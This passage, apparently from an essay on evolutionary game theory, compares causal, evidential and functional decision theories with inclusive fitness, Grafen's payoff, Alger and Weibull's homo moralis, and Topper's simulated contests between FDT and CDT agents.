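A CDT agent that wants to maximise its own payoff plus r times its partner's also gives when rb exceeds c. It treats its partner's act as fixed. Giving lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so its utility changes by rb − c whatever its partner does.

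The two agents choose the same act and expect the same gain or loss from it. In the donation game, each expects to gain 0.2 by giving if r is 0.6 and to lose 0.2 if r is 0.4. Fitness depends only on what they do, so selection on this game cannot favour one over the other. It also doesn't determine how much weight the CDT agent gives its partner's payoff. If r is 0.6, an agent that values its partner's payoff at 0.9 of its own gives just as reliably as one that values it at 0.6.

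According to the tickle defence, the EDT agent keeps rather than gives if it already knows which type it has inherited. The CDT agent still has a reason to give, because that reason comes from its preferences.

An EDT agent that also values its partner's payoff at r would give too readily. Giving is evidence of an extra rb − c for itself and an extra b − rc for its partner. With the partner's gain weighted by r, the total is 2rb − (1 + r²)c, which in the donation game is positive whenever r is above about 0.27. At an r of 0.4, such agents would give and selection would remove them.

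Wild and West find the same kind of double counting in folk inclusive fitness, a measure the biologists Fromhage and Jennions proposed in 2019. It counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to its relatives' help, and adds r times the extra offspring that its own help gives its relatives. For full siblings, help received adds b/2 to an altruist's total and help given adds another b/2, so selection seems to favour altruism whenever b exceeds c, when it actually does so only if b exceeds 2c.

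Fromhage and Jennions correct for this by asking how the total would change if only the individual had acted differently. In Wild and West's example, this correction gives the ordinary inclusive-fitness result. A CDT agent deliberates in the same way, changing its own act while holding everyone else's fixed.

In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johannes Martens likens inclusive fitness to CDT because it makes causal relationships clear. An inclusive-fitness account uses r to weight the help one causes, whereas a direct-fitness account treats r as a probability, reflecting that givers are more likely to receive help. Both accounts contain the term rb, but the direct account does not show why givers receive more help, which could be because they and their partners inherited the same gene or because their giving prompts their partners to give in return.

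The inclusive account is clearer, but Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness*, argues that it applies to fewer cases than the direct account. It requires actor's control, meaning that the effect of an act on its recipient depends on the actor's genes and not on the recipient's. If this condition fails, the direct account may still work. Martens's argument concerns how a theorist should describe selection. It would hold equally for animals that gave because of an EDT-like procedure, so it is not evidence that animals evolve to reason causally.

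### When only one sibling can help

The tie between the two agents depends on both players moving at once. Suppose instead that chance puts one sibling in danger and the other in a position to help, with the same b and c as before. A type that helps at every opportunity loses c half the time, and the other half it receives b if its sibling is the same type. Its advantage over a type that never helps is (rb − c)/2, so it still spreads only if Hamilton's rule is satisfied.

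The altruistic CDT agent follows the rule here too. The selfish EDT agent does not, because when it acts it already knows that it is the safe sibling. Helping is evidence that its sibling would have helped it, but it no longer needs help, so it does not help. It is like the hitchhiker who has already reached the city.

A selfish FDT agent paired with its exact copy would help. It chooses what its decision function returns for whichever sibling is safe, and it counts the cases in which it would have been the one in danger. With clones, helping is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average and never helping is worth 0. Selection among relatives can therefore favour a policy-level procedure over EDT in one-sided cases, but it favours altruistic feelings in a CDT agent just as much.

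### When two cooperators produce something extra

In the donation game a gift is worth the same whatever the recipient does. Okasha and Martens drop this assumption in what biologists call a synergy game. Each of two mutual cooperators gets an extra d, which can be negative if their efforts get in each other's way:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c + d | −c |
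| Defect | b | 0 |

A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, where x is now the share of cooperators. The extra d reaches cooperators that often, so their advantage over defectors is

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x]

Cooperation spreads when this is positive. Unlike in the donation game, the answer can depend on how common cooperation already is.

Okasha and Martens ask which utility function would lead rational players to the same result as selection. They look for the game's Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and compare them with the states where selection no longer changes the population. These players treat each other's acts as given, as CDT agents do.

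They first try the inclusive-fitness payoff, a player's own payoff plus r times its partner's. If such a player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability x, it gains by cooperating when

rb − c + d(1 + r)x

is positive. This differs from the condition for selection by rd(1 − 2x), so the two agree only if d or r is zero or exactly half the population cooperates.

The other candidate comes from a 1979 paper by the biologist Alan Grafen on contests between relatives. A player gives weight r to the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff it actually gets. Write V(i, j) for the ordinary payoff of act i against act j. Grafen's payoff is then

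U(i, j) = r V(i, i) + (1 − r) V(i, j)

A player with this utility gains rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x] by cooperating, which equals the advantage selection gives cooperators.

Suppose b is 2, c is 1, r is 0.4 and d is 0.6, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 and a lone defector still gets 2. The table shows, for each measure, the gain from cooperating instead of defecting.

| Share of cooperators | Fitness | Own payoff plus r times partner's | Grafen's payoff |
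|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| One half | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Near 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

In the top row, a rare hard-wired cooperator meets another 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.04 while defectors earn almost nothing, and cooperation spreads from the start. By contrast, a CDT agent with inclusive-fitness wants, surrounded by defectors, calculates that cooperating would lower its own payoff by 1 and give its partner 2, which it values at 0.8. It therefore defects, and a population of such agents can remain stuck defecting.

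If d is negative, selection can maintain a mixture of cooperators and defectors. When r is 0.6 and d is −0.3, the population settles at about 17 per cent cooperators. Players who wanted to maximise their inclusive fitness would cooperate 42 per cent of the time.

Averaging Grafen's payoff over the population gives a type's fitness, however many acts are available, because the payoff matches the way pairs form. With probability r an individual meets its own type through shared descent, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The economists' *homo moralis* has a utility of the same form.

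The selfish EDT agent also gets the right answer. If its beliefs match the frequencies in the population, its expected payoff from each act equals the fitness of the corresponding type. So in the synergy game, selection favours it over the CDT agent that weights its partner's payoff by r. But a CDT agent with Grafen's payoff again does equally well. The game therefore rules out one kind of altruistic preference but doesn't settle whether successful agents reason causally or evidentially.

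Okasha and Martens conclude that organisms in their model behave as if maximising inclusive fitness only in the game where costs and benefits add up, but as if maximising Grafen's payoff in both games. They leave open whether the result for Grafen's payoff would hold with several partners, interactions confined to neighbours, or more realistic genetics. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from success in the additive game, because the two payoffs there differ only by an amount that depends on the partner's act, so the same choice is best under both.

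### Skyrms's clones

A conflict between inclusive-fitness payoffs and selection can arise even among perfect copies. In Skyrms's example a defector gets 2 against another defector and 7 against a cooperator, while a cooperator gets 1 against a defector and 3 against another cooperator. If the players are clones, r is 1, and adding the partner's full payoff to one's own gives the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
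|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 8 |
| Defect | 8 | 4 |

The best reply to a cooperator is now to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. If individuals were paired at random, the population would settle into a stable mixture with two thirds cooperating. But clones only meet their own type, so they never receive the 8s in the table. Cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, so cooperation takes over.

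Skyrms traces the mistake to multiplying r by whole payoffs, when assortment actually changes how often a type gets one payoff instead of another. If almost everyone cooperates, a defector with random partners would get 7. A defecting clone meets another defector instead and gets 2, which is 5 less. The example is equivalent to a synergy game with a baseline of 2, b = 5, c = 1 and d = −3. Grafen's payoff is 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting whatever the partner does, which avoids the mistake.

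The rejected mixture is still the right answer to a slightly different problem. Suppose clones inherit a probability of cooperating, q, and each decides independently. Two clones with the same q earn 2 + 4q − 3q² each on average. This is highest when q is 2/3, at about 3.33, compared with 3 for clones that always cooperate. The mixture does better because sometimes only one clone cooperates, and the pair then earns 8 in total. Selection would then favour the mixture that the inclusive-fitness payoffs predict. Whether those payoffs are misleading therefore depends on whether individuals inherit a fixed act or a tendency.

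### Do individuals maximise inclusive fitness?

Much of the dispute over inclusive fitness reflects similar differences between models. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that the concept relies on two strong assumptions: actor's control, and effects on fitness that add up. Real animals often violate them. For instance, an animal that gives an alarm call may reveal its position to a predator and then benefit less from the calls of others.

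Birch defends the concept as an approximation for small mutations. If a mutant calls only slightly more often than its neighbours, the effect of the interaction between its calls and theirs depends on the product of two small differences, which is close to zero. Hamilton followed the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher in believing that complex adaptations evolve through many such small steps. Fisher compared evolution to focusing a microscope at random. A tiny turn of the knob has an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot. Later work by the biologist H. Allen Orr suggested that the first steps towards a distant optimum are often larger.

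The outcome of the synergy game can depend on the size of mutations. If individuals inherit a probability of cooperating, q, and a mutant's q is only slightly higher than everyone else's, the mutant spreads when rb − c + d(1 + r)q is positive, which is the inclusive-fitness condition that failed for fixed acts.

In a population that always defects, with the payoffs used earlier (r = 0.4 and d = 0.6), a mutant that cooperates 5 per cent of the time does worse than the residents by about 0.009, while one that always cooperates does better by 0.04. Only mutants that cooperate more than five sixths of the time can spread. If mutations are small, the animals therefore remain defectors and act as if they want their own payoff plus r times their partner's. A single mutation large enough to cross the five-sixths threshold lets cooperation take over.

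Even where the approximation holds, Birch treats the claim that animals maximise inclusive fitness as a conjecture to test in each population. Inclusive fitness determines which small changes count as improvements, but genetics, chance and changing environments can prevent those improvements from arising or selection from accumulating them.

Other disagreements concern Hamilton's rule itself. Van Veelen and colleagues trace them to different definitions of cost and benefit. One definition is what would change if an individual acted differently. Under it, the rule is reliable when switching acts brings the same gain or loss whatever the partner does, which is true of the donation game but not the synergy game. The other definition takes the cost and benefit from the coefficients of a straight-line statistical model fitted to the population. The rule then always gives the correct direction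 of selection, but the coefficients may be hard to interpret. With the payoffs above, the fitted cost of cooperating falls from 0.83 when cooperators are rare to 0.57 when they are common, although the payoffs have not changed.

For van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, such drifting coefficients are a sign that the statistical model is too simple. He derives a family of rules, one for each way in which fitness might depend on the two partners. For the synergy game the appropriate member is

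rb + [r + (1 − r)x]d > c

which is the condition for selection given earlier, with b, c and d all constant. Every rule in the family gets the direction of selection right, so that alone cannot justify preferring one. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the framework as more realistic but notes that it doesn't predict the outcome of selection, which one has to know before applying it. Its purpose is to describe why a trait spread.

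Wild and West offer the most recent defence of the claim that individuals maximise inclusive fitness. They require that an individual can control whatever quantity it maximises, and that selection favours genes that increase that quantity. They deal with synergy by assuming weak selection and splitting the extra benefit equally between the partners. Leaving aside competition between neighbours, cooperation is the more common act in the long run if r(b + d/2) exceeds c − d/2. In the running example the margin is 0.22, the same as in the middle row of the table, where all three measures agree. Inclusive fitness can therefore handle synergy when the question is about long-run averages, but this does not restore the match that Okasha and Martens looked for at every share of cooperators.

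Wild and West also reply to an objection about termites. The objection is that a queen cannot reproduce without her workers, so if the theory credited all her offspring to them, her own inclusive fitness would be zero and no termite should want to be queen. They answer that one should compare each individual's position with what would happen if it switched roles. A queen who changed places with a worker would give up f offspring of her own and help to produce f offspring of a relative, a net loss of (1 − r)f. The worker would gain the same amount, so inclusive fitness predicts that both would prefer to be queen.

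*Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) also criticises Grafen's payoff. It proves that the payoff matches selection in every game with two players and two acts, then argues that it can fail with three acts. In the paper's example, individuals with two copies of a gene cooperate strongly, those with one copy cooperate weakly, and the rest defect. Strong cooperation by everyone is an equilibrium at any r under Grafen's payoff, but the share at which strong cooperators begin to do better than the others depends on r.

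These two findings are compatible. Once nearly everyone cooperates strongly, strong cooperators have the highest fitness in Paternotte's equations too, at any r from 0 to 1. Each of the three types has an average Grafen payoff equal to the fitness he calculates for it, so his example does not show a failure.

Paternotte also explores keeping inclusive fitness by using the fitted costs and benefits as payoffs. An individual's utility would then include the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, which changes as cooperation spreads. Okasha and Martens reject such goals because, if a goal shifts with the population, it is trivial to claim that animals pursue it. Paternotte replies that r is also a population statistic, and that under accepted theories of choice people can care about what would have happened had they acted differently.

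An EDT agent can instead hold the disputed probability as a belief and want only its own payoff. If the young begin to disperse further and r falls within a lifetime, an EDT agent can stop giving as soon as it learns of the change, while a CDT agent with an inherited concern for its neighbours keeps giving until selection weakens that concern.

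## Selection on motives instead of acts

In Okasha and Martens's model, individuals inherit acts, and the utility function only describes the outcome. Economists have also studied populations in which individuals inherit the utility functions themselves.

The economists Güth and Yaari introduced this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Each individual inherits a utility function, which is its type. Individuals meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium, each judging outcomes by its own utility function. The payoffs of the game, not their utilities, then determine how many successors each type leaves. For example, the CDT agent that cares about its partner gains utility from giving to a keeper, but its fitness falls by 1.

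### Hidden types and random partners

An unselfish utility function can still benefit its owner. In *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, Norman (2004) attributes this benefit to the function's effect on how opponents play. For instance, people may make better offers to someone they know is quick to take offence. This only works if others can tell what an individual wants.

If agents can't see each other's types and meet at random, they all face the same mix of partners, who treat everyone alike. The type that picks the act with the highest payoff then does best. In the donation game, hidden altruists who give do worse than selfish agents, just as hard-wired givers do worse than keepers.

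Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* that selfish utility functions are stable in a large set of environments when types are hidden. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, considered every possible utility function in games with finitely many acts. They found that, with hidden types and random matching, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which is how selfish agents would play. Some unselfish preferences can also persist. An agent that values its partner's payoff at 0.3 of its own keeps in the donation game, just as a selfish agent does, so selection does not favour either one.

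### *Homo moralis*

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assumed that individuals cannot observe each other's types but can be more likely to meet their own type. Their index of assortativity equals relatedness, r, in the limit where one of the two types is vanishingly rare.

Assortment can arise without anyone recognising anyone else's type. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a business school changes its ethics teaching, and 40 students in a class of 100 acquire new values. If graduates have an even chance of finding a business partner within their own class, a student with the new values has about a 20 per cent chance of a like-minded partner. Graduates of other schools almost never meet anyone with those values, so r is about 0.2.

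Write π(x, y) for the fitness payoff of strategy x against strategy y. An agent that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* has the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

This is Grafen's payoff with κ in place of r. It combines what the agent actually gets with what it would get if its partner used the same strategy. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. In the donation game, giving reduces the actual payoff by 1 and raises the hypothetical one by 1, so *homo moralis* gives if κ is above 1/2, whatever it expects its partner to do.

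Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that selection favours the *homo moralis* whose κ equals r. To see why, suppose that the residents of a population play x and a few mutants play y. Residents almost always meet one another, so they earn π(x, x). A mutant meets another mutant with probability r and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − r) π(y, x) + r π(y, y)

This is the utility that a *homo moralis* with κ = r would get from playing y against x. Residents of that type already play the strategy that maximises it. If their best reply is unique, a mutant that plays anything else earns less than they do. Alger and Weibull say that the resident type "preempts mutants". Payoffs change smoothly with the number of mutants, so the residents keep their advantage as long as mutants are rare enough.

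The theorem also covers residents of other types. Suppose they have only one equilibrium strategy, and a *homo moralis* with κ = r would not choose it as a reply to itself. Then some other strategy earns rare mutants more than the residents earn, and a mutant that always plays it can invade. This half of the theorem requires a rich set of possible types, meaning that every strategy has a type that always plays it. Neither half rules out mutants that behave just like the residents but want different things.

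The economist Theodore Bergstrom had found a similar result in 1995 for siblings who inherit strategies rather than utility functions. A strategy that selection favours among siblings must be an equilibrium between players he called semi-Kantian, who correspond to *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2. Alger and Weibull later extended their own result from pairs to groups of any finite size in *Evolution and Kantian morality* (2016).

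### Selfishness under weak assortment

The theorem implies that selfish agents are unstable if r is positive and they have a single equilibrium strategy that differs from what the favoured *homo moralis* would do. A version of the donation game in which players can give any amount between 0 and 1 meets these conditions. If a gift of x adds 2x to the partner's payoff and subtracts x² from the giver's, selfish agents give nothing and *homo moralis* gives κ. When r is only 0.1, a few mutants who give 0.1 earn 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.01 on average, while the selfish residents earn 0. Weak assortment is enough because a small gift reduces the giver's payoff very little.

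Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma has a different outcome. Mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 3, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 2. Players choose a probability of cooperating. In equilibrium, *homo moralis* cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) when κ is between 1/4 and 2/3. It always defects when κ is below that range and always cooperates when κ is above it.

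| Degree of morality, κ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff when everyone is this type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 4.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.56 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 5 |

A rare mutant that occasionally cooperates among defectors loses 1 each time it cooperates, because it gets 2 instead of 3. It gains 4 when its partner is a fellow mutant who cooperates, because it gets 7 instead of 3. If its partner is a fellow mutant with probability r, it does better than the defectors only if r exceeds 1/4, which is the lower bound. Similarly, a rare mutant that occasionally defects among cooperators gains 2 each time it defects and loses 3 each time a fellow mutant defects on it, so universal cooperation resists such mutants only if r is at least 2/3.

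When r is below 1/4, both selfish agents and the *homo moralis* with κ = r always defect. Selection acts on motives only through behaviour, so the two have the same fitness and selfishness survives. Full siblings should cooperate two thirds of the time. The result also depends on which mutants are available. If individuals could only cooperate always or never, as in Skyrms's models, cooperators could not invade until r exceeded 1/3.

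Selfishness also survives at any r if nobody's payoff depends on what others do. The action that maximises an individual's own payoff is then also the one *homo moralis* would want everyone to take.

### Kantian and altruistic wants

An altruist values its partner's actual payoff, while *homo moralis* values the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The two often behave alike. When strategies can vary continuously, an altruist that puts a weight of r on its partner's payoff and a *homo moralis* with κ = r satisfy the same first-order condition in a symmetric equilibrium. In the game with gifts of any size, both give r.

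Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with an example suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone plays A and therefore earns nothing. An altruist would play B so that its partner gets 2, and a selfish visitor would play B to get 1. A fully Kantian visitor, with κ = 1, would choose A or B with equal probability, because that is the best strategy if both players must use the same one. On average, this gives the partner only 1 and the visitor 1/2. The Kantian follows a principle that would be good if everyone adopted it, even when following it alone leaves both players worse off than if the Kantian had played B.

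Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* that selection can favour altruists in such cases. In one of their games, each player chooses how much effort to make, and its payoff is four times the larger of the two efforts minus the square of its own. A random signal tells one player to lead and the other to follow. If r is 1/2, the favoured *homo moralis* makes an effort of 2 as leader and 1 as follower, and earns 5.5 on average among its own type. The follower's effort lowers its own payoff by 1 and benefits neither player. It makes the effort only because of what would happen if its partner did the same. An altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1/2 makes an effort of 3 as leader and none as follower. As a rare mutant among *homo moralis*, it earns 6.5 on average, so it can invade.

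Altruism also has drawbacks. In another of the paper's games, players receive four times the smaller effort. With r again at 1/2, altruists can get stuck at any common effort from 0 to 3, while *homo moralis* can get stuck only at efforts from 1 to 2. A population of altruists that makes no effort earns nothing, and mutants can invade it. The motive that selection favours therefore depends on the game and on whether partners can coordinate on different roles.

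### What the theorem depends on

Five assumptions are essential to Alger and Weibull's result:

- Types are private, so a mutant's wants cannot change how its partner treats it.
- The matching process is exogenous: individuals cannot choose or reject partners, and r does not evolve.
- Individuals have correct beliefs about how the population behaves.
- They play a Nash equilibrium given those beliefs.
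- The set of possible mutants is rich enough to include one that can exploit any weakness.

Correct beliefs matter more for the residents than for the mutants. Residents must know what other residents do to choose the strategy that prevents mutants from invading. Once they play it, a mutant that acts differently does worse, whether it has different preferences or is mistaken.

Akdeniz and colleagues found a gap in the part of the proof that deals with equilibrium play. In a smoother version of the larger-effort game with r = 1/2, the favoured *homo moralis* makes an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant that is indifferent between efforts of 1.45 and 1.55, and chooses each half the time, earns about 3.7512 and can invade. The theorem is supposed to exclude such mutants, but Akdeniz and colleagues consider this failure minor. They repair it by admitting only mutants whose utility functions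 are concave at equilibrium, which rules out this kind of indifference. They also show that mutants that behave like the residents while vanishingly rare may behave differently, and do better, once they have any positive share of the population.

More broadly, they question whether the theorem explains human morality. Relatedness within groups seems to have been about as high among human ancestors as among other primates, and people are unusually good at working out what others want. People also behave morally towards strangers, to whom they are unrelated (r = 0). Humans are therefore not an obvious species in which to expect morality if hidden types and assortment produce it. The cancellation effect, which arises when relatives also compete with one another, is a further difficulty.

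### When assortment itself evolves

Assortment can change while preferences evolve, because people can move, join groups or refuse partners, and genes or culture may influence how selective they are. Newton (2017), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, let the degree of assortment evolve too and found that Alger and Weibull's result then fails. In this model, behaviour is unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs or if it is Pareto inefficient, meaning that some alternative would make at least one player better off and none worse off.

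In the prisoner's dilemma above, no behaviour passes both tests. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would earn more by cooperating. Mutants that cooperate and pair only with each other would earn 5 in a population of defectors earning 3. Mutants that defect and accept any partner would earn almost 7 in a population of cooperators earning 5.

Cooperators might protect themselves by matching only with one another. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, report that Kantian types can succeed in Newton's framework if they are parochial in this sense. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wang and Wu let individuals choose their partners instead of assuming such a matching rule. An outcome is stable only if no two individuals would both rather leave their current partners and pair up on terms that each would keep to.

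One successful type in this model is "parochial efficient". It gets no utility from a partner of any other type, and with its own type it wants the highest possible total payoff. In the dilemma above, two such agents cooperate and share a total of 10, whereas a defector and a cooperator would total 9 and two defectors 6. Since parochial agents pair only with each other, rivals must do the same, and no pair of rivals can produce more than 10. Whether common or rare, the parochial type therefore does at least as well as any single rival type.

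This remains true if types are hidden. Individuals then see only labels, such as membership of a group, and know what mix of types each label covers. A parochial agent matched with an outsider gets no utility from the match, so by its own standards it loses nothing by leaving for a new partner who may turn out to be another outsider. In every stable outcome, agents pair only within their own label, and play is efficient in any label that may include parochial agents. Wang and Wu describe these stable outcomes but not the process that leads to them, so their comparison leaves out any fitness parochial agents might lose to impostors during that process.

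Wang and Wu's result also modifies Alger and Weibull's conclusion about which morality spreads. The parochial type wants the highest total payoff for its pair, which may require partners to take different roles, whereas *homo moralis* imagines both partners doing the same thing. Wang and Wu also show that for any type that averages selfishness with concern for the total, there is some game in which a rival type does better.

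### Causal reasoning with Kantian tastes

The agents in all these models reason causally, since each takes its partner's strategy as given. *Homo moralis* cares about the hypothetical payoff π(x, x) without believing that its partner will copy it, and would still care if it knew that its partner would do something else. Alger and Weibull's theorem therefore shows how selection can give CDT agents Kantian tastes, but it does not model competition between CDT and another procedure. Alger and Weibull also show that, when best replies are unique, the same behaviour evolves if individuals inherit fixed strategies and do not reason at all.

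A selfish policy-level reasoner with suitable beliefs would act the same way. Suppose an FDT agent thinks its partner is an exact copy with probability r and otherwise a stranger whose strategy y does not depend on the agent's. If its decision function returns x, it expects r π(x, x) + (1 − r) π(x, y), which is the utility of a *homo moralis* with κ = r.

In a population of FDT agents, however, these beliefs would usually be false, because nearly every partner runs the same decision function. Suppose a population plays the donation game with random matching and hidden types, and a share f are selfish FDT agents while the rest are selfish CDT agents. If everyone knows f, the FDT agents expect 2f − 1 from giving and 0 from keeping, so they give when f is above 1/2. They then earn 2f − 1, and the CDT agents earn 2f. If f is 0.8, the FDT agents earn 0.6 and the CDT agents earn 1.6. The share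 of FDT agents therefore falls until it reaches 1/2, when they stop giving and both types earn 0.

With assortment, an FDT agent meets its own type with probability r + (1 − r)f, and it gives when this is above 1/2. When it gives, its advantage over a CDT agent is 2r − 1, which is positive only if r is above 1/2. The two conditions differ because the agent's choice depends on how likely it is to meet another FDT agent, while its success under selection depends on how much likelier it is to meet one than a CDT agent is. If r is 0.2 and f is 0.8, the FDT agents give, because 84 per cent of their partners run the same function, but they do worse than the CDT agents.

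*Homo moralis* and a policy-level reasoner can also differ when they choose at random. In the larger-effort game without assigned roles, it is best if one partner works hard and the other rests. With r = 1/2, the favoured *homo moralis* spreads its effort evenly between 1 and 2 and earns about 4.33. Akdeniz and colleagues show that a mutant can earn 4.75 by choosing an effort of 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. Two such mutants choose independently, so half the time one works hard and the other rests. *Homo moralis* doesn't do this because it evaluates each effort as if its partner would choose the same effort.

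Akdeniz and colleagues define a generalised *homo moralis* that instead considers what would happen if both players used the same probabilities and then chose independently. A policy-level reasoner would evaluate a randomising rule shared with a copy in this way, and Alger and Weibull's calculation for the prisoner's dilemma works the same way. If κ = r and the generalised type is in equilibrium with its own kind, no rare mutant can have higher fitness. But every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium among ordinary altruists who weight their partner's payoff by r, so a CDT agent with altruistic preferences can behave identically.

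## Simulated contests between causal and functional agents

When types are hidden and partners meet at random, selfish FDT agents lose to CDT agents because they can only give to everyone or to no one. They would do better if they could give mainly to each other. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020, revised 2021), Topper gave simulated agents a way to do this and had FDT and CDT agents compete.

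His main simulation has 10,000 agents of three types: CDT agents, FDT agents and unconditional cooperators. They pair at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, with 100 games per generation. Selection then replaces 1 per cent of the population, and the mutation rate is 0.1 per cent. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets 1. These are the donation game's payoffs multiplied by 3, with 4 added, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 6. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90 per cent of the time.

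### What the signal is worth

A CDT agent ignores the signal, because it gets 3 more by defecting whoever its partner is. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate" on the signal it has just received. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, an observation changes which output the agent imagines setting, so an agent that sees the FDT signal varies only its output for that signal and holds its outputs for the other two fixed. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 3, and it gets 6 in return only if its partner is also an FDT agent and has also seen the FDT signal, because the partner runs the same function on the same input only in that case.

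Suppose the three types are equally common, and a wrong signal is equally likely to name either of the other two types. The calculation for each signal is then:

- **FDT signal:** the partner is an FDT agent with probability 0.9, and such a partner has seen the FDT signal with probability 0.9. Cooperating brings in 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86 and costs 3, a gain of 1.86.
- **CDT signal:** the partner is an FDT agent with probability 0.05, and such a partner has also seen the CDT signal with probability 0.05. Cooperating brings in 0.015 and costs 3.
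- **Cooperator signal:** the figures are the same as for the CDT signal. An unconditional cooperator will cooperate anyway, so the FDT agent exploits it.

FDT agents therefore cooperate on the FDT signal and defect on the others. The table shows each type's average payoff against each kind of partner, and overall in the first generation.

| | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Against FDT | Average |
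|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the first two kinds of partner, because they sometimes mistake these partners for FDT agents and cooperate. They more than make up for this when they meet other FDT agents. Unconditional cooperators die out first. If CDT and FDT agents are then equally common, FDT agents earn about 5.28 and CDT agents 4.15. The gap widens as FDT spreads, and when only a few CDT agents remain, they earn 4.3 while the population average is 6.7.

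### Why rare FDT agents defect

An FDT agent's calculation depends on how common its type is. If only 1 per cent of the population are FDT agents, the FDT signal correctly identifies an FDT agent in 0.9 per cent of meetings and wrongly labels some other agent in 4.95 per cent, so a partner with that label is an FDT agent only about 15 per cent of the time. Cooperating would gain the agent 0.83 on average and lose it 3. Rare FDT agents therefore defect on every signal, just as CDT agents do, and selection favours neither type over the other.

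With these payoffs, FDT agents start to cooperate once they make up about 6.5 per cent of the population. This threshold rises steeply as the signal gets less accurate. The last column of the table shows what share of the population must cooperate in response to the FDT signal for those agents to earn more than CDT agents, if only those two types remain.

| Accuracy of the signal | FDT agents cooperate above | Cooperating beats CDT above |
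|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 50% |

These thresholds can explain why, when Topper varied the accuracy, FDT had no advantage at 0.6 or below but dominated from about 0.65. If each type starts with a third of the population, FDT agents are at first too rare to cooperate at either accuracy, so they and the CDT agents defect and drive out the unconditional cooperators. FDT and CDT agents then each make up about half the population. That is enough for FDT agents to start cooperating at an accuracy of 0.65, but at 0.6 they need 62.5 per cent, which they could reach only by chance.

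Topper says that FDT agents begin to cooperate when the types are nearly equal in number. This is consistent with an accuracy of 0.65, but at 0.9 they should begin much sooner.

In another run, CDT agents outnumbered FDT agents by nine to one at the start, and FDT overcame them only when the simulation included mutation. This result depends on which errors the signal can make. If a wrong signal is equally likely to name either of two other types, the FDT share of 10 per cent is already above the 6.5 per cent threshold for cooperation. But if the signal can name only CDT or FDT, it labels a tenth of CDT agents as FDT. A partner labelled FDT is then an FDT agent only half the time, and cooperating would gain 2.7 and lose 3. The threshold rises to 12.2 per cent, so the FDT agents defect and get the same payoff as the CDT agents. Mutation can then break the tie. Because CDT agents are far more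 common, random mutation turns more of them into FDT agents than the reverse, until there are enough FDT agents to start cooperating.

Topper also tried six sets of randomly chosen payoffs. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Once unconditional cooperators have gone, an FDT agent with a 90 per cent accurate signal cooperates if

0.9 p (R − S) > P − S

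where p is the probability that a partner with the FDT label really is an FDT agent. With the original payoffs, p must exceed 5/9. If mutual cooperation paid only 5, p would have to exceed 5/6. At 4.2 no value of p would be high enough, since the chance of an error would outweigh the small gain from mutual cooperation. FDT agents would then never cooperate, and they would tie with CDT agents however common they were.

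### Contests with a predictor

Topper's second contest uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds 1,000. The predictor puts 10,000 in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only the larger prize on seeing both boxes full. There are 3,000 agents, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find the second one empty. They earn 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = 1,100 on average. FDT agents leave the 1,000 if the second box is full and take it if the second box is empty. They earn 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 on average.

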